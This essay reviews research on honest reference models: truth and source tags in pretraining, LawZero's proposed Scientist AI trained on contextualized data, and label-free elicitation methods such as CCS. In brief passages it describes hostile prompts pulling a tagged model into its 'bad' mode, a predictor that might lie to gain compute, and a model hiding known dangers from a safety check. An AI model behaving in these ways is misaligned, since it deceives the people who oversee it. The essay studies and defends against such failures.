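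Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score of the model's output about thirteenfold, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. "Ability" in the table means how close the model's output is to that of GPT-3, a much larger model. On other tests of language ability, conditional training roughly matched ordinary pretraining, but it did worse than filtering at writing working programs.

The researchers also tested whether they could introduce the scores later in training. They took ordinary models that had finished 50% or 90% of their training and used the scores only for the remainder. On personal information, the misalignment score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with tags from the start, 0.0018 when the feedback began halfway and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. Tagging from the start also made the model more resistant to hostile prompts. After ten rounds of automated attack, it did as badly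 as a late-trained model did after one. Its output still got worse with each round, with no sign of levelling off.

The paper lists falsehoods first among the problems with internet text, but none of its three tasks tests for them. All three test for faults that are visible in the text itself, such as insults and phone numbers. But "The Battle of Hastings was in 1066" and "The Battle of Hastings was in 1067" look equally plausible, and a model can learn which one follows the "good" tag only if it has some way to determine the date. The thirteenfold reduction is therefore a poor guide to what truth tags would achieve.

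The programs that assigned the tags also graded the output. This is reasonable for coding style, where the checker more or less defines the standard. For truth, it would show only that the model had learned to produce text that the scorer rates as true.

### The classifier inside a tagged model

A model trained this way can also judge text that someone else wrote. Give it the same passage twice, once after each tag, and see under which tag it finds the passage more probable. Bayes' rule turns the two answers into a probability:

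P(bad | text) = p·L_bad / (p·L_bad + (1 − p)·L_good)

L_bad and L_good are the probabilities the model gives the text after each tag, and p is the overall share of text that is "bad". The probability of any particular passage is tiny, so people usually work with its natural logarithm, the log-likelihood.

A passage with a log-likelihood of −20 after "bad" and −22 after "good" is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as probable after "bad". If 10% of text is "bad", the odds that the passage is "bad" are 1 to 9 before reading it. Multiplying by 7.4 gives odds of about 0.82 to 1, or a probability of 45%. So although the passage fits the "bad" tag much better, it is still slightly more likely to be "good", because most text is "good". If 50% of text were "bad", the same passage would be "bad" with a probability of 88%.

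A single word that is 7.4 times as common after "bad" would produce that whole difference. In an advertisement for skin cream, "miracle" might be such a word. The calculation is sound, but it can't show whether the model is responding to a false claim or to the way false claims are usually worded.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used a similar built-in detector in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They scattered a warning tag through harmful passages in the training data, so the model learned to predict the tag wherever text turned harmful. While the model writes, a search procedure considers several continuations, checks how probable the warning tag is as the next token after each, and discards the half where it is most probable. A version for truthfulness would steer away from sentences after which the model gave a "false" tag a high probability.

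They then fine-tuned the finished models on harmless mathematics problems, which often weakens safety training, and attacked them with harmful requests. About 8% of attacks succeeded when the tags had been present in pretraining, compared with about 30% when the tags appeared only in fine-tuning. In the same study, deleting all training text except that with the safest score raised the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 43.8%. The researchers attributed this increase to the model never having seen unsafe text.

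A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), found that the best time to introduce this kind of safety data and tagging depended on how the model generated text. Starting at the beginning of pretraining worked best with the search procedure, but with ordinary generation it was best to start in the middle.

### Where could a truth score come from?

The main obstacle to a deception filter is that nobody can tell from a page what its author believed. Truth tags avoid this obstacle because checking a claim against the world doesn't require knowing who wrote it. However, the tags measure truthfulness instead of honesty. An old textbook's sincere mistake would get a "bad" tag, and an airline notice that hides a fault by selecting true facts would get a "good" one.

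Professional fact-checkers would give the most trustworthy scores, but there is far too much text for them to check. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size of K2-Horizon's, holds about 600 billion sentences. One person checking a sentence a minute would need more than a million years. Fact-checkers could realistically label examples for training a classifier, or check a few thousand widely repeated claims.

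A classifier takes little enough compute to run on a whole pretraining corpus. *TRACE* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that rates the reliability of a text from 0.1 to 1.0. Its developers put all of each publisher's articles in either the training set or the test set, so the model couldn't do well by remembering which publishers were reliable. It could still do well by recognising a style that sounds reliable. Its instructions list logical coherence and the number of viewpoints as criteria alongside accuracy, so it could rate a careful, balanced article highly even if the article is wrong.

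Developers could also score each publisher and give every page its publisher's score. This takes very little work, but good newspapers make mistakes and quote liars, and people disagree about which newspapers are good. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) argues that source ratings should not decide a fact-checker's verdict, partly because people can dispute the ratings.

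The last option is to have a language model tag the text. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) scored answers for truthfulness without human labels, either by checking their claims against reference texts or by using the model's own confidence. Label-free elicitation methods such as ICM could also supply tags.

In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined a model's confidence with outside checking. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write short biographies and split each one into separate facts. The model rated how likely each fact was to be true, and the researchers removed the least likely facts until enough of the rest agreed with Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned the model on the trimmed biographies, each paired with the accuracy level it met. This is conditional training with a number instead of a tag, but it happens after pretraining.

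When asked for a completely accurate biography, the original model never produced one, while the fine-tuned model did 23.6% of the time. When asked for 80% accuracy, the fine-tuned model reached that level only 18.7% of the time. A completely accurate biography also meets the 80% standard, so asking for complete accuracy met that standard more often than asking for 80% did. The model seems to have learned to be careful when asked for complete accuracy, but not much about the levels in between.

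### What happens when the scorer is wrong

Many people wrongly believe that humans use only 10% of their brains. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 pages on the subject, of which 600 repeat the myth and 400 correct it. A scorer that wrongly rates the myth as true might put a "good" tag on 90% of the pages that repeat it (540 pages) and 30% of those that correct it (120 pages). A model trained without tags would learn from all 1,000 pages, 60% of which repeat the myth. A model trained with tags and prompted with "good" would imitate the 660 pages with that tag, 82% of which repeat it.

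Here the tags have made the model less truthful, and a filter using the same scorer would do the same damage. The model's internal classifier wouldn't reveal the problem because it learned from the same tags, so it would rate the corrections as probably "bad".

Tags supplied by the models themselves add a risk of circularity. If a model that treats a myth as true tags the corpus, its successor will repeat the myth more readily after the "good" tag, and may tag the next corpus with more confidence. The two models' agreement isn't evidence that they are right, because the successor learned from the first model's tags.

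Such tags can still be useful. If a scorer is right 70% of the time and its mistakes are random, the correct version will collect more "good" tags across many pages about the same fact, and the new model can become more accurate than the scorer. But repeated mistakes, such as common misconceptions, don't cancel out this way.

Models sometimes confuse what is true with what sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) showed models examples whose truth or falsity was obvious, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. It then tested them on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. A model that had learned to track plausibility instead of truth would do badly. Performance switched back and forth during pretraining instead of steadily improving, so a developer can't assume the latest checkpoint will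 be the best judge of truth.

### What models learn from source tags

Source tags might still carry useful information about truth, because accurate writers tend to have other features in common. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that models use these shared features to group authors into truthful and untruthful types, without labels. Its evidence is that fine-tuning on one set of facts made a model more truthful on topics the fine-tuning didn't cover. If this is right, tagging a small set of well-checked text could affect far more than that set.

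The largest experiments on source tags were meant to make training more efficient. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's web domain before its text for the first 90% of pretraining. They left the domain out for the last 10% so the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well on average as an ordinary one trained on 240 billion.

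Starting the prompt with a web address could also steer the model. On a test of common sense, it got 60.9% right when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, it scored 38.5% with no address in the prompt, compared with 35.2% for a model trained the ordinary way on the same amount of data. But the ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens scored 37.8%, as did one trained on better-selected pages, so most of the gain may come from the model being better trained overall.

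Replacing each domain with a random string worked just as well, averaged across ten benchmarks. The benefit to training came from showing which pages came from the same site, not from the sites' names. By the same reasoning, calling a tag "true" wouldn't make it any more effective at teaching truth.

The closest thing to a recent test of truth tags is by Li, Cai and Shen (2026), in *KoCo*. They had a 4-billion-parameter language model label each page by source (academic, government, personal blog and so on), by type of content, and by how long the information would stay valid. They then took the 1.6-billion-parameter model from the earlier study and trained it on 8 billion more tokens with these labels. TruthfulQA scores were as follows:

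| Extra training | No label in the prompt | Label or address chosen for the test |
|---|---|---|
| None (web domains only) | 36.3% | 36.1% |
| Ordinary text | 35.2% | not reported |
| Better-selected text | 35.5% | not reported |
| Labelled text | 36.6% | 40.4% |

The labelled training made little difference when the prompt had no label. Adding a suitable label raised the score by nearly four points, the largest gain from prompting on any of the five tests. It is encouraging that such crude labels helped at all on a test of misconceptions, but a score of 40% still leaves many misconceptions. The labels also describe kinds of page, not whether the claims on them are true, and TruthfulQA doesn't test whether a model says what it believes.

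A tag might also affect which claims a model treats as true. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using random strings as tags. They gave famous people made-up aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions saying who each alias was, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with one tag always matched the answers, and definitions with the other never did. They then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, half with each tag, without any questions about them. The model answered questions about the new aliases better when the definitions had carried the reliable tag. It had learned more from those definitions, although nothing in the second round of training rewarded it for doing so.

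The effect was small and barely appeared in models with fewer than a billion parameters. The data were also artificial. On one test, the model did even better with a brand-new tag, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

The most worrying result for truth tags is that when the reliable tag was right only 95% of the time, the model absorbed that tag's false definitions more than the other tag's true ones. A truth scorer with 95% accuracy would be very good, but a model could still absorb its mistakes more than correct text it had marked "bad". Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly warn that widely repeated conspiracy theories or misunderstandings could look consistent enough for a model to treat them as reliable.

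Other evidence suggests that a source's standing has little effect on what models believe. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on synthetic documents asserting false facts, and varied whether the people and institutions in them were famous, invented or absent. This had no strong effect on how far the models believed the claims. That is compatible with the random-tag result if models learn to trust a marker only after it has reliably predicted accuracy in their training data. The random tags predicted accuracy perfectly or nearly so, while a famous name on the web predicts it only loosely. A truth tag would be closer to the random tags, which makes its successes more useful but its errors more dangerous.

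### The "bad" mode stays in the model

A model trained on text with both tags can be prompted to write either kind. *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models* (Rallio, 2023) demonstrated this with readable content labels, which turned the same model into a helpful chatbot or a very unhelpful one. Korbak's models tended to produce toxic text after "bad", even though the threshold was so strict that about 95% of sentences, most of them harmless, carried that tag. A model trained with truth tags could similarly write convincing falsehoods on request.

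Developers could delete the "bad" token before release. This removes the easiest way to trigger the behavior it controlled, but that behavior is still in the model's weights, and ordinary text can bring it back. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Steerable by Design* with a model trained on both Wikipedia and Reddit. Such a model has to infer from the text so far which source it is continuing, so whoever writes that text can make it write like Reddit by including a few Reddit-like sentences. Similarly, a prompt full of confident falsehoods could pull a model towards its "bad" mode.

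Castillo and colleagues' remedy is to keep the tags out of the text. Their 3-billion-parameter model receives tags through a separate channel, so it can use them when processing text, but the text can't change them. Hostile prompts were much less effective at overriding these tags than at overriding the instructions given to comparable models. The design also helps with another problem: developers normally have to choose their tags before an expensive training run and can't add one later. Castillo and colleagues trained with 844 tags, derived from features that another language model had learned, so that developers could describe new goals as combinations of them. The model still has a "bad" mode, however, and whoever controls the channel can select it.

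For a reference model, the tag has to stay in place during later training. Suppose a tagged model is honest 99% of the time after "good" and 20% of the time after "bad". If it behaves as though the tag were "bad" 10% of the time when there is no tag, and as though it were "good" otherwise, it is honest 91% of the time without a tag. In the first section's example, with a reward gap of 1 in favour of the dishonest answer and β = 0.25, training against the tagged reference produces a model that is honest 64% of the time, compared with 16% for the untagged reference.

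In theory, the existence of a "bad" mode makes no difference, because the KL penalty depends only on the probabilities the reference model assigns after "good". In practice, it may be easier for reinforcement learning to bring out a behaviour the model already has than to build one from nothing. A reward for lying might then quickly trigger the "bad" mode, even with the "good" tag still in the prompt. The 2023 study doesn't settle this. Korbak and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty only to fine-tune ordinary models, and they left those runs out because the results were worse than with supervised fine-tuning.

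## Can training data separate what was said from what is true?

Training data can in principle separate the two, because even a false statement is good evidence that somebody made it. "The Sun revolves around the Earth" is false, but "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth" is true, and a model can learn about Ptolemy from the second sentence without accepting the first. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives this example in a non-technical account of the most developed proposal of this kind. Since recording claims this way doesn't show which are true, the model has to infer that by working out what would best explain why people made them. The case that training can produce such a model still rests more on mathematical argument than on experiment.

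The proposal comes from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory. Their "Scientist AI" would estimate the probability that a statement is true, and they would train it on data that has gone through epistemic contextualization.

Like conditional training, this method keeps deceptive text, but it doesn't require anyone to judge whether each sentence is true. To tag "This cream cured my eczema" for truthfulness, a scorer has to judge whether the cream worked. To contextualize it, a program only has to record which account posted it, on which site and on what date, and that record is true even if the reviewer was paid to lie.

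### Two kinds of record

Every record in a contextualized dataset is either a factual observation or a communication act, and its wording has to show which. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven statement. A communication act is the event of a named source saying something, recorded with the venue and date. By default, text counts as a communication act, even when it is a claim in a scientific paper.

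| Original | What the dataset would hold | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|
| A program's output | This program printed 42 when run on this input | Factual observation |
| A machine-checked proof | The theorem | Factual observation |
| A Flat Earth web page | The Flat Earth Society's FAQ claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s² | Communication act |
| A claim in a physics paper | These physicists claimed this, in this journal, on this date | Communication act |
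| "Hello!" | Yoshua Bengio said "Hello!" | Communication act |

The Flat Earth record is an example from the paper. Flat Earthers claim that things appear to fall because the Earth accelerates upward, which accounts for a falling apple as well as gravity does. But gravity is slightly stronger at the poles than at the equator, which would not happen if a flat surface were pushing everything up at the same rate. Bengio and colleagues expect the model to give the upward acceleration claim a negligible probability because it conflicts with most of the other data. The model still learns from the record what the Flat Earth Society says.

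A greeting is neither true nor false, and people disagree about whether moral claims can be true or false. But a record that someone said "torture is wrong" is true or false either way, so developers can include moral and political arguments in the dataset without taking a side. *Building Honest Reference Models* does not promise that the model will find the moral truth.

Contextualization could also preserve some of the information lost when developers cut documents into pieces. If each piece keeps its source, a paragraph of satire is still labeled with the name of the satirical site. Attribution is harder when one source quotes another, as in a newspaper's account of a trial, because the record needs both. It is also harder for the large amount of web text that has no named author or is an unmarked copy. The paper sets requirements for the program that would handle all these cases but gives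 no finished algorithm.

### How reports become probabilities

Suppose a claim X has a 50% chance of being true before any source is considered. Two sources that are each right 80% of the time assert X, and one that is right 60% of the time denies it. If the sources are independent, each assertion multiplies the odds of X by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the denial multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The odds become 4 × 4 × 0.67, or about 10.7 to 1, so X has a probability of about 91%.

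If the second source merely copied the first, it adds no evidence, so the odds are 4 × 0.67, or about 2.7 to 1, and the probability is about 73%.

Copying matters far more at the scale of the web. In the previous section's example, 600 pages repeat the brain myth and 400 correct it. A model that treated every page as an independent source with 80% reliability would multiply the odds in favour of the myth by 4 for each of the 200 extra pages that repeat it, and end up at about 10^120 to 1. Contextualization supplies names and dates that might reveal the copying, but the model still has to detect it.

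The same arithmetic can account for lies without identifying them. Suppose half the reviews on a shopping site are paid for and always favourable. The other half are from real buyers, who are right 80% of the time about whether a product works. A review will then be favourable 90% of the time if the product works and 60% of the time if it doesn't. If we start out thinking the product has a 50% chance of working, a favourable review raises that to only 60%. An unfavourable review, which must be from a real buyer, lowers it to 20%. Filtering out the paid reviews would require finding them, but this calculation requires only a rough idea of how common they are.

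Estimating reliability is harder, because the model isn't given a figure like 80%. It can give more weight to sources that agree with each other, but sources can also agree on something false. The three sources' statements would be exactly as likely if X were false and the sources were right 20%, 20% and 40% of the time. Reports about a single claim therefore can't distinguish mostly truthful sources from mostly mistaken ones. The model needs measurements it can check the sources against, or a prior assumption that people are usually right.

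### The hidden variable and the Explainer

The Scientist AI is supposed to learn all this from one rule. Whenever a record reports that someone claimed X, training must treat "X is true" as a hidden variable, meaning a statement that might help explain the report but whose truth nobody has observed. The model has to give X a probability rather than accept it as true, and training adjusts that probability according to how well X helps explain the data.

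A second component, the Explainer, generates other hidden statements. For the Flat Earth record, these might be that the society's members distrust official science, or that they needed some account of why things fall. The predictor then estimates how likely each statement is to be true. Good explanations should recur. For example, one fact about a chemical compound can explain what hundreds of papers report about it, while a model that only imitated the papers would have to account for each one separately.

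The predictor can answer a question in one step, like intuition, or more slowly with the Explainer's help. The Explainer proposes several sets of relevant statements, the predictor samples whether each statement is true, and the system averages the resulting answers. For an unproved conjecture, one of these statements might be that a certain proof sketch works. The system can also show people the statements it used.

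### Training with no stake in the outcome

The target of training is a Bayesian posterior, which is what an ideal reasoner would believe after seeing all the data:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here y is the statement in question, x is any context given with it, D_n is the dataset of n records, and P_0 is the prior, the beliefs held before seeing the data. The proposed prior is broad and favours causal explanations with short descriptions. The proposal requires a training loss that is zero only when the predictor matches the posterior on every question, but it doesn't specify a loss function. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly, so a real predictor would only approximate it.

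"Honest" has a special meaning here. An honest predictor gives the answer that its prior and data support, whatever effect the answer will have.

To keep a prediction's effects from shaping the predictor, the authors forbid any training signal based on what happens after the prediction is released. Developers can't reward the predictor for good outcomes or choose between saved versions by comparing their accuracy after deployment. If they later want to use what they observed, they have to add it to the dataset for a new training run. Bengio explained on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that a system rewarded for its future accuracy might lie now to get more computing power or to make the world easier to predict.

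Some forecasts affect their own outcome. If voters trust the system, predicting that a candidate will win could make that candidate win, and predicting that the rival will win could be just as accurate. The predictor therefore has to estimate what would happen if the system released a given forecast. Separate code, which people can inspect, then selects what to release. This code also uses the predictor to estimate how much each answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

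### What the paper proves

The main theorem is about the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the odds of some specified harm too far even with that safety check in place. The theorem groups predictors by their training loss and bounds the chance like this:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss group before training, when the networks are random. C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If R is one in a million and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in 1,000. The proof is short because the theorem assumes that C exists, and the rest is multiplication.

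The argument that R is tiny assumes that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users, and the predictor checking its messages must miss the danger in 100 messages to each user. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 errors is 10^−20,000.

The paper presents that number as an illustration and doesn't assume independence. The number is probably a very poor guide, because a neural network's errors tend to have common causes. If one predictor in 1,000 has a blind spot for slow manipulation, it could miss all 10,000 messages for the same reason, and R would be at least one in 1,000.

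Even a tiny R wouldn't establish that training is safe. If R were 10^−20,000 and training still produced dangerous predictors 1% of the time, C would be at least 10^19,998. The theorem would hold, but its bound would not be reassuring. The safety case therefore depends on C being small, and the argument for that is informal. Training doesn't reward predictors for the consequences of their predictions, so nothing in particular should make it favour dangerous ones. This is a good reason to expect less danger than from reinforcement learning, but it doesn't give a value for C. The paper acknowledges that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice, and that experiments could show a proposed value of R to be too low but couldn't by themselves confirm it.

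The paper also proves that confident errors become rare if the predictor converges on the posterior. For example, with enough training there should be very few questions on which the predictor is more than 95% sure while the posterior is below 90%. This follows almost directly from the assumption of convergence. Several other assumptions matter as much:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
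| Some causal model that the system can express is correct | Every available explanation is wrong in some respect |
| More data keep revealing more about the true causes | People keep recording the same kinds of thing and never the rest |
| Nobody chose the data to steer the result | Someone floods the web with forged sources |
| Facts explain reports better than other reports do | People mostly repeat one another |
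| Factual wording means what people take it to mean | "X is true" comes to mean "experts say X" |
| The ideal posterior, with the safety check, is itself safe enough | Many small, acceptable risks add up |

The paper does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or the safety of agents that developers might build around the predictor. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's press release for the paper, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

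The guarantees also require developers to train the predictor only on contextualized data, so they can't start from an existing language model, which has already learned from raw text. They would have to contextualize a whole pretraining corpus and train a new model on it.

### Does a factual question keep its factual meaning?

Direct observations are plentiful in mathematics and computing but rare in psychology, history and politics, where nearly all the evidence is what people have said. A model might learn what "X is true" means for theorems and then misuse the phrase when answering questions about people.

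Bengio and colleagues reply that the hidden-variable rule gives the model practice with factual wording in every field. Each report that a politician lied trains the model to estimate whether the politician did lie. Words should also keep their meaning in hidden statements, because the same words appear in observations and claims. A model that misread "the minister took a bribe" would have trouble with its paraphrases, translations and contradictions, and with the bank records.

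Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the model needs some verified facts, mainly to learn the language for describing the world as opposed to what people say about it. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said he could imagine the method working well outside the hard sciences or failing completely. Bengio answered that it would fail by giving uncertain answers, with probabilities far from 0 and 1.

The model could also fail by confidently answering a different question. For example, it might learn to treat "X is true" as "careful experts say X". The two nearly always agree in mathematics and computing, so the verified facts from those fields would rarely expose the mistake. Expert opinion also explains what people write very well, and it stays consistent across paraphrases and translations. For much of the twentieth century, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, when the main cause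 was often a bacterium, so doctors' beliefs explain the content of 1970 textbooks better than the bacterium does.

A good causal model would include both the bacterium and the doctors' mistaken belief, and laboratory data would help it separate them. Experiments would have to show whether training produces that model. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, an audience member asked Bengio (2025) which part of the plan might prove hardest. He said that hidden variables might drift in meaning, a possibility he had arguments against but couldn't completely rule out.

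The paper proposes some useful tests. Researchers could ask a model about the same claim in factual wording and as something a person said, and check whether the answers differ when they should. They could also reword or translate the claim, or test factual wording in fields where the model had seen mostly reports. The most informative questions would be ones that experts got wrong and for which the training data contain enough measurements to show the error.

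### Who decides what counts as verified?

Engineers would decide which data counts as fact, one source at a time. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that nobody would have to rule on individual statements. An engineer might approve a library of machine-checked proofs or a log of program outputs, and everything in it would count as fact. This is much less work than checking each sentence and leaves less room for political judgement, since few people dispute what a program printed.

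Scientific data are less clear-cut. Bengio suggested that they might need their own wording, because an instrument can be noisy and an experimenter can cheat. The paper limits factual observations to measurements, computations and proofs, but gives as an example "The Earth orbits the Sun", which is a conclusion people drew from centuries of measurements. That conclusion is safe, but if engineers can treat well-established conclusions as facts, someone has to decide which ones are well enough established.

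Mistaken factual records could cause serious problems. Bengio said he was fairly sure that a small percentage of them wouldn't make much difference. That may be right for the model's overall accuracy, but the mathematics treats each claim recorded as fact as certain. In the example with three sources, a mistaken factual record of X would raise its probability from 91% to 100%, and a thousand reliable denials couldn't lower it. The tag experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues pointed to a similar danger.

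*Building Honest Reference Models through Pretraining Data and Label-Free Elicitation* proposes handling rare errors by checking the data for suspicious records and having the system express more doubt. A simpler precaution would be to record most measurements as reports from instruments, so that a faulty thermometer counts as an unreliable source. But then almost nothing except proofs and program outputs would be recorded as fact, which would make it harder for the model to learn factual language about anything else.

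An attacker would have a strong reason to get false data into an approved source. In other sources, contextualization offers some protection, because a planted web page is evidence only that the page made a claim. Bengio said in his 2025 talk that developers would have to secure data collection and make sure a page came from the site named in its record.

### Can beliefs stay unspoken?

A model might work something out without stating it, which is part of the problem researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues say their design only partly solves this problem. The hidden variables are ordinary sentences, so anyone can ask about them directly. An answer in factual wording should give the model's own estimate rather than what a person would say.

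Training also penalises the model when its stated probabilities are inconsistent. Suppose it assigns a 99% probability to a valve being stuck open, and a 99% probability to the room flooding if it is. To be consistent, it must then put the chance of a flood at about 98% or higher. To hide the danger consistently, it would also have to misstate one of the first two probabilities, and then any others that depend on that one.

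This check works only on what the model puts into words. If the network represents the stuck valve but the model never mentions it in an explanation, the stated probabilities can all be consistent and still leave out the danger. The authors concede that some internal beliefs might not be expressible as statements, but argue that a predictor which used such beliefs to cause serious harm would still have to make many coordinated errors. This returns to the argument about R and C.

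Bengio described the result as an asymmetry in which the system's answers may omit some of its knowledge, but are honest when they express confidence. That could be enough for a safety check, since people can refuse any action the system is unsure about. But the claim holds only as data and computing power grow without limit. A real system that left out the valve might confidently give the ordinary chance of a flood, say 1%, instead of reporting that it was unsure.

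### From design to experiment

As of November 2026, the Scientist AI was still under construction, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian magazine article. The July press release described the experiments as proposals. None of the papers listed on LawZero's *Research* page test contextualization, but the list omits the July 2026 paper and may omit others.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero planned to release the program that contextualizes data first. It would then train small models from scratch, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, and compare each with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. It would also fine-tune larger existing models on contextualized data and check whether their scores on deception tests improve during training. Fine-tuning gives up the mathematical guarantees but costs much less. Its effect on ability may be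 difficult to measure, because LawZero found that almost any fine-tuning lowered the benchmark scores of most openly available models it tried. Bengio suspects their developers had trained them to do well on those benchmarks.

Ordinary models may already do some of what contextualization is meant to achieve. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that if the internet filled up with pages calling the Earth flat, an ordinary model would learn to say so, while a contextualized one would only learn more about the people who wrote them. Wiblin, whose questions are the closest thing here to outside criticism, pointed out that current models mostly reject conspiracy theories despite being trained on plenty of them. Bengio agreed but said the greater problem was errors and biases that most people share. Those are also the hardest cases for contextualization, since nearly all the sources agree.

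Even a successful Scientist AI couldn't directly replace a reference model. Computing a KL penalty requires the probability that the reference would give each possible answer, while the Scientist AI estimates the probability that a statement is true. "Water is wet" is almost certainly true, but it is a bad answer to a question about tax. Bengio and colleagues argue that the predictor could in principle recover ordinary next-word probabilities by estimating which words a source would write next, but a model used that way would again imitate its sources, including the dishonest ones. The predictor seems better suited to checking another model's answers, and LawZero plans to use it first as a safety check on other companies' AI agents.

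## How can a model's beliefs be drawn out without labels?

Label-free elicitation relies on true claims never contradicting one another, and on some of them usually helping to predict others. So the most consistent way to mark a thousand claims true or false may be close to how the model itself would judge them. Unlike the Scientist AI, this method requires no rewritten corpus or new pretraining run.

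The idea works well on standard tests. On three tasks, models trained on labels found by ICM, the best-known method, scored within about a point of models trained on the correct answers. Later work found that much simpler methods do nearly as well, and that the consistency rule revealed some of the answers on one of those tasks.

### CCS: looking inside the model

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) started this line of work with Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They write out a yes-or-no question with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", so that exactly one of the two texts is true. They run both through the model and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes the text. Then, without changing the model, they train a probe, a simple classifier that turns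 the activations for a text into a probability that the text is true.

The two texts differ most obviously in their last word, which is "Yes" in one and "No" in the other. A probe that detected only this word would look perfectly consistent, but its output would contain no information about cats. To prevent this, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. After this normalisation, the last word no longer separates the two groups.

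The probe then learns to minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Here p⁺ is the probability the probe assigns to the "Yes" text, and p⁻ is the probability it assigns to the "No" text. The consistency term on the left is zero when the two add up to one. The confidence term on the right discourages the probe from satisfying the consistency term by answering 0.5 to everything.

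| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe that assigns 90% probability to "cats are mammals" has the same loss, 0.01, as one that assigns 90% to "cats are not mammals". So CCS can sort texts into two groups but can't identify the true one. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to identify it, but they also describe a method that doesn't need them. The method joins one claim from each group with "and". One of the two claims is false, so the joint claim is false, and the group the probe puts it in must be the false one. This works only if the model represents the truth of both joint and simple claims.

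Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers gave 83.7%. CCS was also about half as sensitive to the wording of the question. The models are from 2022 or earlier, so the accuracy figures are dated, but the comparison between methods is still informative.

In the more interesting test for honesty, the researchers tried to make the models say false things by putting a series of absurd answers before each question, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. The direct answers of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is weak evidence that the model represented the right answers while giving wrong ones. Most of the other models hardly reacted to the absurd answers, and sensible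 answers in the same position had a similar effect, so the extra text may just have confused UnifiedQA. CCS accuracy also fell, from 81.0% to 73.5%, when the researchers read activations from the part of the network that produces the output. They did not test any model that was actively lying.

It is also unclear how much the loss contributes. Burns and colleagues tried a simpler method that subtracts the activations for the "No" text from those for the "Yes" text and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. This method has no consistency or confidence term, and it reached 70.1%. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) concludes that the paired texts may account for much of the performance. In these datasets, truth was apparently the largest remaining difference between the two texts once the effect of the last word was removed, so almost any method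 that looked for a large difference would find it.

Activations also mix a model's belief with how it has been told to answer. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the question "Is the proposed answer correct?" When they changed "correct" to "incorrect", the probes' AUROC (the chance of ranking a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing) fell from 0.815 to 0.650. They then compared activations for the same answer under different instructions, found the few directions that shifted with the instruction (typically eight), and removed them from the probe, which brought AUROC back up to 0.802.

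Finding those directions takes no labels, but the probes in the main results were trained on correct answers. Jang and colleagues also trained probes without labels, using the model's own ordinary verdicts. The corrected probes still recovered the ordinary verdict in cases where the reworded question had led the model to express the opposite. This is close to what a test of honesty needs, because the probe's reading of the model's judgement stayed the same when the model's statement changed. But these models were mishandling an awkward instruction and had been given no reason to lie.

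### ICM: searching for labels that support one another

ICM needs only the model's outputs. Its developers, Wen and colleagues, give a base model a list of claims, each followed by "True" or "False", and search for the set of labels that the model finds easiest to predict from one another. They call this property mutual predictability:

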